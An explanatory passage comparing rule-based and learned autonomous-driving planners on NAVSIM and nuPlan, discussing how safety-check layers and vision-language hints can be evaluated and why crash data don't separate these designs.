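In *DriveZero*'s comparison on the standard set, no planner that learned from human examples matched the rule-based PDM-Closed, but planners trained by reinforcement learning without human examples beat it. PDM-Closed did much worse on the hard set, where both of the newer planners that learned from human examples beat it when traffic followed the recording.

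The reactive tests also favour rule-based planners, an advantage that disappeared in the more realistic traffic of *nuPlan-R*.

The rule-based planner PDM-Closed remained competitive on the hardest NAVSIM scenes, which test whether a planner can recover from a changed starting position. Given exact object positions, it scored 56.6, compared with 55.6 for *DriveZero*'s teacher, which also received exact positions, and 57.1 for the best camera-based system in the *DriveZero* comparison. NAVSIM's progress measure favors PDM-Closed because it uses that planner as its reference. Even so, the score suggests that simple rules can still compete with learned planners when perception is perfect. No real car has perfect perception, so these results don't show that a modular car would be safer on the road.

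### Adding and removing a check

Researchers can measure what a safety layer contributes by testing the same system with and without it. In the clearest such result, from Gao and colleagues' openpilot study, a hand-written speed rule prevented about four-fifths of the front collisions in simulation. The test would exaggerate the rule's value if the learned model had come to depend on it during training.

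*DriveZero* tested a different kind of check. Its teacher normally takes the action its policy ranks highest. In the test, it also sampled up to 63 alternatives, simulated about one second of driving after each, and switched only if one scored clearly better. This raised the average nuPlan score from 93.0 to 93.6. Scores rose by 1.2 points on hard scenes with recorded traffic but did not improve on hard scenes with reactive traffic.

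This check used the same reward and learned estimates of future reward as the original training. It could catch a poor choice between actions, but not a danger that the reward left out, such as running a red light. An independent layer could catch such a danger if its rules covered it.

A checker can also reject safe plans. Suppose a car makes ten plans a second and one plan in a million is dangerous. If the checker wrongly rejects one safe plan in 10,000, it will reject about 100 safe plans for every dangerous plan the car makes, or one safe plan about every 17 minutes. If the car brakes hard each time, the checker could cause rear-end collisions. Its value therefore depends on both how many dangerous plans it catches and what the car does after a rejection.

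### Reasoning in words

Waymo uses its vision-language model to provide hints rather than to control the car directly. If a vehicle is on fire beside an otherwise clear lane, the model can prompt the car to take another route. Waymo says such models have too little spatial awareness on their own and are too slow for real-time control. If a model takes two seconds to respond, a car at 25 mph travels 22 metres in that time.

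Mobileye is dividing its driving software in a similar way. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that a new layer will handle slower reasoning about context while the existing system makes immediate safety decisions.

Neither company's account shows that using language in driving software reduces crashes. Waymo says language models are crucial in situations such as police hand signals, yet in November 2026 it recalled its whole fleet partly because cars failed to stay stopped for those signals. It isn't clear from the recall whether the fault was in the language model, another part of the software or the connection between them.

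Benchmark scores don't show a clear benefit from language models either. In the *DriveZero* comparison on NAVSIM, two camera-only systems built on vision-language models, AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive-1.0, scored 89.1 and 90.7. iPad, a camera-only planner without a language model, scored 91.7. But the systems differ in other ways, and four-second scenes from ordinary traffic rarely include the unusual situations in which language should help most.

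A written explanation would be useful for safety if it revealed why the car was about to act. The simplest test is whether the explanation matches the path the model chooses. A model fails if it writes that it will wait for a clear view but pulls out without one. But a model could pass by writing a plausible explanation for a path it chose for other reasons.

A stricter test changes the explanation while keeping the images the same. At the junction, researchers could replace "the view is blocked" with "the road is clear" and measure whether the planned path changes. If the path stays the same, the words probably had little influence on the decision. A changed path would show that the words affect the decision, which means a mistake in them can cause a crash. Waymo's published accounts include no results from either test for its hints, so they don't show how reliably the hints affect the car's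 driving.

### Why crash records don't separate the designs

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes shows that a learned driver with a checking layer can be much safer than average human drivers. The figure doesn't show how much the layer contributes, because Waymo hasn't published a crash rate for the same cars without it. Comparing Waymo's fleet with Tesla's, which uses an end-to-end system, can't show this either, because the fleets differ in much more than software design. No public crash data compare designs on otherwise similar cars, and none isolate the effect of language reasoning.

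Waymo could provide better evidence without removing the layer from its cars. It could publish how often the layer rejects a path, along with simulations of what would have happened if the car had followed that path. Outsiders could then estimate how many collisions the layer prevents and how many it causes by stopping the car unnecessarily. These estimates would still depend on how the simulated road users behave, but they would separate the layer's effect from the effects of Waymo's sensors, maps and choice of streets.
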